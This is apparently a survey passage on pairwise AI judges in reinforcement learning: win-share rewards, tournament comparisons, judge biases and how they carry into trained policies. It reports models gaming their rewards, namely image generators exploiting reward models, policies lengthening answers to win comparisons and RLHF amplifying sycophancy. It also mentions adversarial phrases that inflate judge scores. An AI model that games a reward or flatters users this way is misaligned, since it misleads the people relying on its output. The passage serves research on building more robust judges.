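### Rewarding a response for its share of wins

Most recent methods that query a pairwise judge combine GRPO with the self-play reward from the previous section. The judge compares every pair of the G responses in a group, and each response's reward is its number of wins divided by G − 1. This reward is a rough estimate of the response's win rate against the current policy. In a group of eight, each response is compared with seven others, and the estimate for a response of average quality has a typical error of about 19 percentage points.

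The larger problem is the number of judge calls. Judges often favour the response in one position, so a careful developer asks about each pair in both orders. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, so comparing them takes 56 calls, while scoring each response takes eight. With 16 responses, comparison takes 240 calls and scoring takes 16.

### Pref-GRPO

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. Earlier image generators trained with GRPO had learned to exploit their reward models. When Wang and colleagues trained on scores from the reward model UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated and image quality collapsed after about 160 steps.

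"Pref-GRPO: Pairwise Preference Reward-based GRPO for Stable Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning" attributes reward hacking to GRPO's normalisation. A model that scores images one at a time often gives similar images almost the same score, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns small differences into large advantages, which the paper calls illusory. It argues that rewarding each image by the share of pairwise comparisons it wins avoids this problem, because those shares spread out between 0 and 1.

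That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO rescales both kinds of reward to the same spread. If eight images are equally good and the judge guesses, some will still win more often than others by chance, and GRPO will amplify those differences too. What shares of wins do remove is the size of the gaps. Suppose four images score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.90:

| Score | Advantage from the score | Share of wins | Advantage from the share of wins |
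|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.81 | −0.57 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 0.82 | −0.32 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| 0.90 | +1.70 | 1 | +1.34 |

Using comparisons instead of scores reduces how much an image gains from a flaw in the scorer that would give it an unusually high score. In a group of eight images, the largest possible advantage from scores is 2.65, while the top image in a consistent ranking gets 1.53.

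Wang and colleagues tested this change separately. They kept UnifiedReward as the scorer, but compared the scores within each group and used each image's share of wins as its reward. This needs no extra model calls. The drift towards dark images was much weaker, which suggests that the size of the scores had caused much of it. A bias that changes which image ranks first would still affect the rewards.

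| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Shares of wins computed from those scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Shares of wins from a pairwise model | 69.5 | 70.5 |

UniGenBench and GenEval both test whether an image matches its prompt. Converting the scores added less than a point on each benchmark, while replacing the scorer with a pairwise model added 5.1 points on UniGenBench and 2.4 on GenEval. But the pairwise model, UnifiedReward-Think, also reasons in text before it answers, so the experiment cannot show how much of that gain came from seeing two images together.

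Running the comparisons in parallel kept the extra time moderate. With eight images per group, asking about each pair once raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step. With 16, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

### Making fewer comparisons

Comparing two long reports takes much longer than comparing two images, so researchers who train AI agents have looked for ways to skip most of the pairs. These are the calls needed for eight responses, with each comparison made in one order:

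| Method | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| Score each response | 8 |
| Compare all pairs | 28 |
| Compare seven responses with the eighth | 7 |
| Knockout tournament | 7 |
| Knockout seeded by comparisons with one response | 14 |
| Compare each new response with the current best, median and worst | Up to 18 |
| Rank all eight in one call | 1 |

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these on travel planning. Its fixed opponent was the response the policy writes when it always chooses the most probable token. The judge compared each of the other seven responses with this one and scored both. This takes few comparisons, but the judge never directly compares two responses that both beat the opponent, so it may miss a small difference between them.

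In an ordinary knockout tournament, the second-best response goes out immediately if it meets the best in the first round. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the comparisons with the fixed opponent to seed the tournament, so that the strongest response first met the weakest. They ranked the responses by how far each one got and used the ranks as rewards.

The policy trained with the fixed opponent beat the benchmark's reference answers 27.8% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the seeded knockout and 32.9% for all pairs. Double elimination reached 30.2%, using as many comparisons as the seeded knockout but random seeding. The seeded knockout appears to do almost as well as comparing all pairs, with half the comparisons. But the test had 250 questions, which gives each figure a sampling error of about 3 points, so the exact order of the formats is uncertain.

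In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues report 41.8% for ArenaRL and 16.4% for GRPO with single scores, which was no better than the model before reinforcement learning. They argue that scores become useless as the policy improves, because all the responses score between, say, 0.8 and 0.9, and the judge's random variation is as large as the real differences. But ArenaRL's judge read the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer, while the judge that gave the scores read only the answer, so some of the gap may come from that extra information.

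Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, ran plain knockouts several times with a new random draw each time. In a single knockout of eight, half the responses finish with no wins and so receive the same reward. Adding up wins over several draws separates them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports:

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training hours | Score after first epoch | Score after second epoch |
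|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Yang, Chen and colleagues highlight the three-knockout run. After the first epoch, it beat comparing all pairs by 6 points with a quarter fewer calls, but after the second it scored lowest of the comparison methods. Each result comes from one training run, and adding a fourth knockout lowered the score by 6 points at first and later raised it by 7, so differences of this size may be noise. The same Qwen model judged responses in both training and the final test, so the test may favour any policy that has learned to match its judgements.

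The hours are also a warning against counting only calls. One knockout used fewer calls than single scores but took five times as long.

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) uses tournaments for reasoning tasks when a programmatic check cannot distinguish between the responses in a group. As each response finishes, the judge compares it with the current best, median and worst, so judging can start before the slowest response is done. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the group's size. A group of 16 responses needs at most 42 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120.

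These opponents differ in strength, so a response's raw win rate would partly depend on which opponents it was compared with. *Reasoning Arena* corrects for this by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results within each group. The method thus queries a pairwise judge directly but reintroduces the assumption that each response has one score. If the judge's preferences do not fit this assumption, the scores will again depend on which pairs were compared.

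Showing the judge the whole group and asking for a ranking takes the least compute, because one response orders every pair. In Yu's LunarLander tests, rankings by two Gemini models agreed with the true order on 64% and 66% of pairs. Direct comparisons, which Yu tested on a smaller sample of the pairs, agreed on 65% and 66%. A ranking cannot express circular preferences. Eight long reports may also be harder to rank than eight short descriptions of a landing.

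On long tasks, a judge can also provide fewer labels by comparing attempts at only some steps. Yu compared all pairs at every tenth step, using about 10% of the labels, and the basic method kept 99% of its return on HalfCheetah. Comparing one random pair per attempt at every step used about 15% of the labels and kept only 81% of the return.

### Training a scorer on comparisons

A developer can also use pairwise data to train a judge that scores one response at a time. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a critique of a response and then a score. For each labelled pair, the model critiques and scores each response four times. A score for the preferred response gets a reward if it is above the rejected response's average, and a score for the rejected response gets one if it is below the preferred response's average. Reinforcement learning then makes the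 rewarded critiques more likely.

The result resembles an ordinary reward model, except that it reasons in text and its scores vary from one attempt to the next. Song, Xie and colleagues also tried rewarding the model in proportion to the predicted strength of the preference. Training collapsed because the model kept pushing the two scores further apart after they were in the right order, as DPO's loss also tends to do.

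Training Qwen2.5-7B on general questions with the new 32-billion-parameter scorer raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 47.9% to 54.0%. The pairwise judge RRM and a Bradley-Terry reward model both gave smaller gains. RRM compared each of eight responses with four others, making 32 comparisons per prompt, while the new scorer needed eight scores. Averaging four of the scorer's ratings for each response raised accuracy to 56.6%, which also beat the result with a second pairwise judge, RM-R1.

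The scorer took 210 seconds per training step and RM-R1 took 560. Building the scorer took 22 hours longer than building RM-R1 but saved 61 hours during policy training.

### A pairwise model with linear cost

The General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced, keeps the ability to represent circular preferences but reads each response only once. It describes a response with k arrows, each in its own flat plane, called a subspace. To compare two responses, it looks at the angle between their arrows in each subspace:

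log-odds of A over B = sum over subspaces of λ × (length of A's arrow) × (length of B's arrow) × sin(angle from B's arrow to A's)

Here λ is the weight of the subspace. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of every angle, so the two probabilities always add up to 1.

In a subspace with λ = 1, three responses could have arrows of length 1 pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. Each response is then 120° ahead of the previous one, and the first is 120° ahead of the third, so each beats the one behind it with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. The log-odds around this circle add up to 2.6, while under a Bradley-Terry model they would have to add up to zero. If all the arrows point in nearly the same direction, the angles between them behave almost like differences between scores, and the model comes close to Bradley-Terry.

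For eight responses, the network runs eight times to produce the arrows. The 28 comparisons are then simple arithmetic.

### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to train a policy with GPRL, a variant of GRPO. In each subspace, GPRL averages a response's results against the rest of its group. It then rescales these averages to the same spread in every subspace and adds them up to get the response's advantage.

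Rescaling each subspace separately stops any one of them from dominating. Suppose the averages have a standard deviation of 0.4 in one subspace, which mostly tracks length, and 0.05 in two others. Without rescaling, a response that is one standard deviation above average in the first and one below in the other two has a total of 0.4 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.3 relative to the average, so training would reinforce it. With rescaling, the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so training would discourage it.

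GPRL also tracks how the differences between responses are distributed across the subspaces. If one subspace's share grows much larger than it was at the start of training, a controller reduces that subspace's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs on UltraFeedback prompts. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model and the General Preference Model to the same public comparisons and used 8-billion-parameter versions of both. On AlpacaEval 2, GPRL's length-controlled win rate was 56.5%, against 41.9% for GRPO with the Bradley-Terry model. Removing parts of the method gives some idea of where the 14.6 points came from:

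| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Average response length (GRPO = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model | 41.9% | 100 |
| GPRL with one subspace | 44.2% | 92 |
| GPRL with three subspaces on a shared scale | 52.3% | 111 |
| GPRL with three subspaces, without the controller | 52.8% | 92 |
| Full GPRL | 56.5% | 85 |

With one subspace, GPRL did only slightly better than GRPO, which scored 43.2% according to the paper's appendix. Adding two more subspaces on a shared scale raised the score by 8 points, and that version is close to running ordinary GRPO on the model's overall preferences. Rescaling each subspace separately then added 4 points and made responses shorter. A single subspace can already represent circular preferences, so that ability probably explains little of the gain.

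The headline gap also depends on when training stops. GRPO with the Bradley-Terry model peaked before the third epoch and then declined. GPRL without the controller reached 55.9% after the second epoch, almost as high as the full method scored after either the second or third. By the fifth epoch it had fallen to 47.8%, while the full method was still at 56.5%. The controller therefore mainly helps when training runs too long, and a developer who tests checkpoints could get most of its benefit by stopping earlier.

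The pairwise model did not help other training methods. With SPPO, replacing the Bradley-Terry model with the General Preference Model lowered the length-controlled win rate from 42.6% to 39.5% and made responses 22% longer. With General Preference Optimization, a similar method designed for this model, the rate fell from 40.4% to 39.0% and responses became 65% longer. The 2-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern. In all four cases the ordinary win rate rose, so the policies won more comparisons partly by writing longer responses.

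SPPO and General Preference Optimization combine the subspaces into one number before training and generate new responses only once per round. GPRL keeps the subspaces separate and samples new responses at every step. Its advantage seems to come from combining the pairwise model with this kind of training, though no experiment varies only the sampling. Umer and colleagues also describe weights that change with the prompt, but their listed settings weight all three subspaces equally, so the results do not test the changing weights.

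### How much the comparison itself adds

Pairwise judges usually differ from Bradley-Terry reward models in two ways, because they see both responses and they reason in text. Song, Xie and colleagues provide a way to separate these. They trained three judges from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 human comparisons and measured how often each picked the better response:

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
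|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Written critique and score of one response | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Written comparison of two responses | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

Most of the pairwise judge's advantage over the Bradley-Terry model disappears when the single-response judge can also write. Seeing both responses helped on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small changes in content, and hurt on JudgeBench. The single-response judge's main weakness was ties, which made up 8.2% of its verdicts. Averaging two scores per response reduced ties to 2.3%.

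Normalisation can matter as much as the choice between comparing and scoring. Two of the scoring methods in *Tournament-GRPO* gave each report separate scores on several criteria. Ordinary GRPO combined these scores before normalising and reached 41.2 after the second epoch. A variant called GDPO normalised each criterion separately, as GPRL does with its subspaces, and reached 50.7, level with comparing all pairs. GDPO was 2 points behind GRPO after the first epoch, so a single run is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Still, the result shows that a policy trained on scores for individual reports can match one trained on every pairwise comparison, with 8 judge calls per prompt instead of 28.

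## What biases judges show when comparing and when scoring

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish judgement errors, which occur when a judge lacks knowledge, from judgement biases, which occur when something unrelated to quality sways it. Accepting 7 as the square root of 36 is a judgement error. A bias pushes many verdicts in the same direction, so collecting more verdicts does not average it out.

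Four biases come up most often with AI judges:

- Position bias favours a response because of where it appears, such as first.
- Length bias favours longer responses even when they are no better.
- Style bias favours a tone or layout, such as confidence, flattery or attractive formatting, regardless of the content.
- Self-preference favours the judge's own responses, or those of closely related models.

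Position bias can arise only when a judge sees two or more responses together. The other three biases can affect both scores and comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often a bias turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. They took pairs of responses that people had labelled, added a feature such as a confident tone to the worse response, and weakened or removed it in the better one. To test position bias, they moved the worse response into first place. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong.

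| Feature favouring the worse response | Qwen3-8B, comparing | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comparing | Reward model built on Qwen3-8B, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 41.2% | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| Confident tone | 17.7% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Agreement or flattery | 26.9% | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.4% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| First position | 45.8% | 9.6% | Not applicable |

The reward model was much less sensitive than Qwen3-8B itself to length and tone, but no better on formatting. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, because the reward model had also trained on a large set of preference data. When length favoured the worse response, other reward models of about the same size got wrong up to 38% of the verdicts they had otherwise got right. Claude, which compared responses, handled length slightly better than the best reward models, so the choice of judge can matter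 as much as whether it compares or scores.

Self-preference also varies widely between judges. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) compared the rating each judge gave its own answers with the average rating from the other judges. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the others did, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. The other judges are an imperfect standard because they may share biases.

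A judge that scores one response can have a different kind of position bias. Developers often give it a rubric, a list of possible scores with a description of each, and the judge can favour a score because of its place in that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged five-point rubrics so that every score appeared equally often in every place. An unbiased judge would then choose the score in each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the one listed first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the one listed first. Reordering the rubric changed which response ranked first on 15–41% of prompts.

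### The same answer in a more confident tone

Researchers have to test the same judge by comparison and by scoring to separate the effect of the format from that of the judge. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* did this with four open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, using conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark. They then had another model rewrite the rejected answer in a confident, wordy or flattering tone, without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes, and asked the judge again.

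| Tone added to the rejected answer | Preferences reversed when comparing | Preferences reversed when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were not consistently more robust. When comparing responses, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model reversed 33% of its preferences, and the 70-billion-parameter model reversed 38%. Position bias is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers combined verdicts from both orders. A reversal is not necessarily a mistake, since MT-Bench has no objectively correct preferences. A neutral rewrite would show how many reversals come from rewording alone.

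A second test had correct answers because each prompt included three formatting rules that a program could check. The researchers told the judges to assess only those rules, so when both responses followed all three, the right verdict was a tie. In these cases, the judges declared a tie in 2–7% of comparisons, although the instructions allowed it, but when scoring the responses they gave equal scores 85–93% of the time.

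The researchers then paired a correct response with one that broke some of the rules. Judges could usually identify the correct one, whether they compared the responses or scored them. Making the incorrect response sound more confident made comparisons much less accurate when that response broke one or two rules, but hardly affected the accuracy of scores.

### What a coarse scale hides

Some of this robustness may come from the scale, which ran from 1 to 7. Suppose a judge's underlying impressions of two answers are 6.2 and 5.9, and a confident tone adds 0.4 to the second. In a direct comparison, the second answer now wins by 6.3 to 6.2. If the judge scores in whole numbers, rounding hides the same bias, because both answers get a 6 with or without the confident tone.

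*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that adding a second of silence to each end of a speech recording barely changed the score one judge gave it, but in direct comparisons that judge preferred the padded clip only 7% of the time. Other judges gave mixed results or many ties.

Rounding probably doesn't explain everything. In the formatting test, scores could reflect a broken rule even though tone barely affected them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* also describes weighting each possible score by its probability, which should produce fractional scores. The high rate of exact ties suggests that either the researchers rounded the results or the judges put almost all their probability on one number.

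Equal scores are correct when two responses are equally good, but judges also give them to responses that differ in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses both by scoring and by comparing. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and 59.8% of pairs tied. When comparing, it called a tie on 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, comparison matched the label 78.5% of the time. Landesberg took those labels from an existing dataset without examining how they were made, so this figure measures agreement with the labels more than true accuracy.

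A finer scale may not prevent ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs with a 9-point scale and 20% with a 99-point scale. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, broke these ties and picked the right response 72–73% of the time. The probabilities therefore reflected a difference between the responses that the most probable scores did not show. Averaging could also reveal a preference for a certain tone that the most probable scores did not show, so a developer who adopts it should test for style bias again.

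Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that AI and human ratings agreed most closely overall on a scale from 0 to 5, so a scale with more levels does not necessarily bring AI scores closer to people's.

### Unstable winners

When two responses are nearly equal, a judge comparing them can pick a different winner from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each. The judges also scored every answer separately 50 times on a 10-point scale. The mean scores of the two answers in a pair differed on average by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

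The judges still tended to pick winners. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same judge's most common verdict on that pair. The figure was 6% or less for about half of the 29 pairs but above 20% for 8 of them. Setting the judges to always choose the most probable token reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Single scores were noisy too, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the typical gap between the answers. Both formats therefore struggled to separate these pairs, but a comparison reveals this only if the judge calls a tie or a developer repeats the question. On average, a majority vote needed 11 comparisons to match the verdict from all 50 trials 95% of the time.

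GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan treats as position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had written the A answers, so self-preference could explain part of the result. The pairs were deliberately close, so the rates may be lower for more varied responses. They may also differ for other judges, since both of these came from OpenAI.

### Where comparison does better

A judge comparing two responses can be swayed by tone, but the same sensitivity helps it detect small differences in quality. Whether this improves accuracy depends on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested four judges on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. The table gives each judge's best result in each format when they averaged over its possible verdicts.

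| Judge | Scoring one response | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 63.9% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second response. The smaller models recovered part of their lost accuracy when they were asked to score both responses in one prompt instead of naming a winner.

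More recent judges also do modestly better when comparing than when scoring. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash against people's ratings of news items. Comparing instead of scoring raised agreement with those ratings by up to about 4 points. It usually helped even when the human ratings of two items were only one point apart on a seven-point scale.

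Judges can also agree more when they compare responses than when they score them separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judges assessed six candidate responses to each of 300 situations. Their estimates of how much better one candidate was than the others correlated at 0.71 when they compared each candidate with a human-written reference, and at 0.36 when they scored each separately. To reach a correlation of 0.8, a developer would need about seven scores per candidate but fewer than two comparisons, which can offset some of the extra work of comparing. Comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings 73% of the time, against 63–69% for scores. For ratings of general quality, however, separate scores were fairly reliable.

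Better verdicts on pairs do not always lead to a better final choice. Landesberg also had judges pick the best of four responses, either by scoring each one or by comparing all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26% of the possible improvement over a random choice when scoring and 12% when comparing. GPT-5 achieved 80% and 69%. Scoring did better in both tests, the opposite of the result in the 7,000-pair test, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts.

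### Responses that mislead the judge

*The Comparative Trap* (2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse response has features that can mislead a judge. The model was right 46% of the time when scoring and 42% when comparing. Asking it to reason before comparing lowered its accuracy to 29%. All three results are worse than random guessing, which would give 50%, but they may not apply to stronger models.

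*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found that scores are more vulnerable than comparisons to another kind of manipulation, in which a short phrase improves a judge's verdict on almost any text. A phrase can inflate a score just by pushing the judge towards the highest number, but it can only win a comparison made in both orders if it gets the judge to favour the first response in one order and the second in the other. The researchers suspect that this is only part of the explanation.

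These results are compatible with the tone experiments because a change of tone creates a contrast between two otherwise similar answers, while an adversarial phrase can raise a score without any contrast. A developer who tests a judge against only one of these manipulations may miss its weakness to the other.

### What changes for human raters

People also tend to agree more when they compare. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues had professional translators assess the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

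| Language pair | One at a time | Errors marked side by side | Choosing the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Simply choosing the better translation barely improved agreement. Marking errors side by side helped more, partly because the translators treated shared mistakes more consistently. When the same error appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, they marked it the same way 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together.

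The translators produced more ties when comparing translations than when scoring them separately, while AI judges show the reverse pattern. For Chinese to English, 7% of pairs tied when the translators assessed each translation separately, and 19% tied when they chose the better one. The separate scores were sums of weighted errors, so marking one error inconsistently could give equally good translations different scores. The frequency of ties therefore depends on the scoring scale as well as on whether the judge sees both responses.

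Comparison also removes differences in how strictly people use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and 1s and 5s made up 10% of one expert's ratings and 81% of another's. Their rankings agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs, although some experts never called a tie and others called one up to 26% of the time.

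High agreement can just mean that the choices were easy. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people agreed 95% of the time about which caption fitted its image better, but many of the pairs differed greatly in quality. People can also agree because they share a bias. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* cites earlier research in which human raters, like AI judges, favoured assertive answers. Repeating that paper's tone experiment with people would show whether comparison strengthens the preference in them too.

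## How a judge's bias reaches the trained model, and how to correct it

A bias that changes a few of a judge's verdicts can change most of a trained model's responses, because training multiplies small differences in preference. The Bradley-Terry formula and the KL penalty determine the size of the effect.

### From the judge's verdicts to the policy

Suppose a judge adds b to the log-odds of a response with some feature, such as bold text, whenever the other response lacks it. Write r for a response's true score, and let f be 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it does not. The judge's log-odds of A over B are then

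r(A) − r(B) + b × ( f(A) − f(B) )

This equals the difference between r(A) + b × f(A) and r(B) + b × f(B), so the biased verdicts still fit the Bradley-Terry form exactly. With enough data, a reward model learns the score r + b × f. The bias can't be detected from the loss, because the model's predictions match the labels.

The best policy for this score multiplies each response's reference probability by e^((r + b × f)/β). This makes the odds of the feature e^(b/β) times as high as they would be after training on an unbiased judge. A judge with b = 0.5 picks the response with the feature 62% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal. With β = 0.1, this bias multiplies the odds of the feature by e⁵, or about 148. The table shows the effect on a feature that would appear in 1% of responses after training on an unbiased judge.

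| β | Factor on the odds | Share of responses with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 99.6% |

Using DPO instead of a separate reward model does not remove the bias. DPO trained on the same labels reaches the same policy if the network can express it, because its implicit reward also has to fit r + b × f. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that, on the same skewed data, a reward model scored the biased response higher in 76.9% of pairs and DPO's implicit reward did so in 74.4%.

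Training for win rate against a fixed opponent weakens the effect of the bias at the same β, but it weakens the effect of quality about as much. Among otherwise equal responses, the feature raises the win rate by 12 percentage points, so with β = 0.1 the odds grow by a factor of only 3.4. A real quality gap of 0.5 also adds only about 12 points. A developer who lowers β to get the same improvement in quality therefore also restores most of the bias. Win rates still cap the effect of very large biases.

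### When the bias varies between responses

Real judges don't add the same b to every response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Under their analysis, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

(average of e^(score/β) over agreeing responses) / (average of e^(score/β) over correcting responses)

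Both averages are over the reference policy's responses. With a large β, this ratio depends mainly on which group has the higher average score. With a small β, a few very high scores can dominate it.

Suppose every response that corrects the user scores 0, while 90% of responses that agree with the user score −0.2 and the other 10% score 1. Agreeing responses have the lower average score, −0.08. With β = 10, training makes agreement slightly rarer. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2,200, because the policy shifts to the few agreeing responses that score 1. A developer who compares only average scores would not predict this increase.

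The average also depends on how strong the judges' preferences are. If an agreeing response beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth 99% of the time, its average log-odds are negative. Weak training would therefore make agreement less common, even though the response wins most of its matchups.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n selection chose agreeing responses more often as n grew, and on the others it chose them less often. The average score therefore predicted the direction of the change in these tests, although the theory allows exceptions.

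### Why position bias is different

A reward model scores one response at a time and isn't given the position in which the judge saw it, so the score cannot depend on that position. The same is true of DPO's implicit reward.

Suppose response A's true score is 1 higher than response B's, and the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The judge prefers A 88% of the time when A is first and 50% of the time when A is second. If the order is random, A wins 69% of the time overall, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.8. Position bias shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse it, and the policy changes about as much as it would with an unbiased judge and a 25% larger β.

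Randomizing the order of the responses is essential. If a dataset always lists one model's responses first, a judge that favors the first response will also favor that model's style, and a reward model can learn that preference.

A judge queried during training puts its position bias into the reward. Suppose it compares each response in a GRPO group with the same opponent, and all are equally good. With the same position effect, a response wins 73% of the time when shown first and 27% when shown second. If the order varies within the group, GRPO tends to reinforce the responses shown first. This averages out over many prompts, but the added noise can hide real differences in quality.

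Asking about each pair in both orders gives all of these responses an expected win rate of 50%, but it doubles the number of judge calls. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids the extra calls by fixing the order for each prompt. Every response in the group then gets the same position bonus, and subtracting the group's average removes most of it. The bonus can still shrink differences between win rates. When the policy's responses come first, one that is better than the opponent by 1 wins 88% of the time and an equal one wins 73%, a difference of 15 points instead of the 23 there would be without the bonus.

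The order of responses can have a large effect even on judges built for training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order moved the accuracy of the pairwise judge RRM by 46 points on one instruction-following benchmark. On another benchmark, reversing the order moved the accuracy of a version of RM-R1 by 12 points.

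Developers can also train the judge to be more consistent. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) penalizes the judge when its verdict changes with the order of the responses, and *J1* (2025) trains on both orders of each pair. On a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, J1's 70-billion-parameter judge was right 72.9% of the time in one order and 72.3% in the other, but changing the order reversed 21.9% of its verdicts. Similar accuracy in both orders can hide many reversals, so developers have to compare the verdicts on each pair.

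The judge in *Writing-Zero* (2025) at first favoured the second response. During reinforcement learning, its average preference moved towards an even split, but the split still varied from batch to batch until the researchers weighted the training against position bias.

### How little skewed data it takes

Format bias is easier for a reward model to learn, because bold text and lists are visible in the response itself. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced such a bias from the data to the policy. They deleted every UltraFeedback pair containing the format they were studying, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had it. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs that differed only in that format.

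| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Higher score for bold text | Higher score for a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The derivation explains why so few pairs were enough. Only pairs that differ in format provide direct evidence about the format bonus, and the researchers had deleted all such pairs from the original data. The formatted response won every added pair, so the loss kept falling as the bonus grew. Ordinary data would also contain pairs in which the formatted response loses, which would limit the bonus. The percentages do not measure the size of the bonus, b, because even a bonus of 0.01 on every formatted response would win every test pair.

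Zhang and colleagues next used the reward models to train policies. For offline DPO, they generated five responses to each prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Bold text and lists became more common with every reward model, including the one trained without skewed pairs.

They also compared offline and online training, starting from a model that used less formatting. Online DPO trained on 60,000 prompts in three rounds of 20,000. After the first round, its policy used about as much formatting as an offline DPO policy trained on all 60,000, and by the end it used much more. PPO also produced more formatting than offline DPO.

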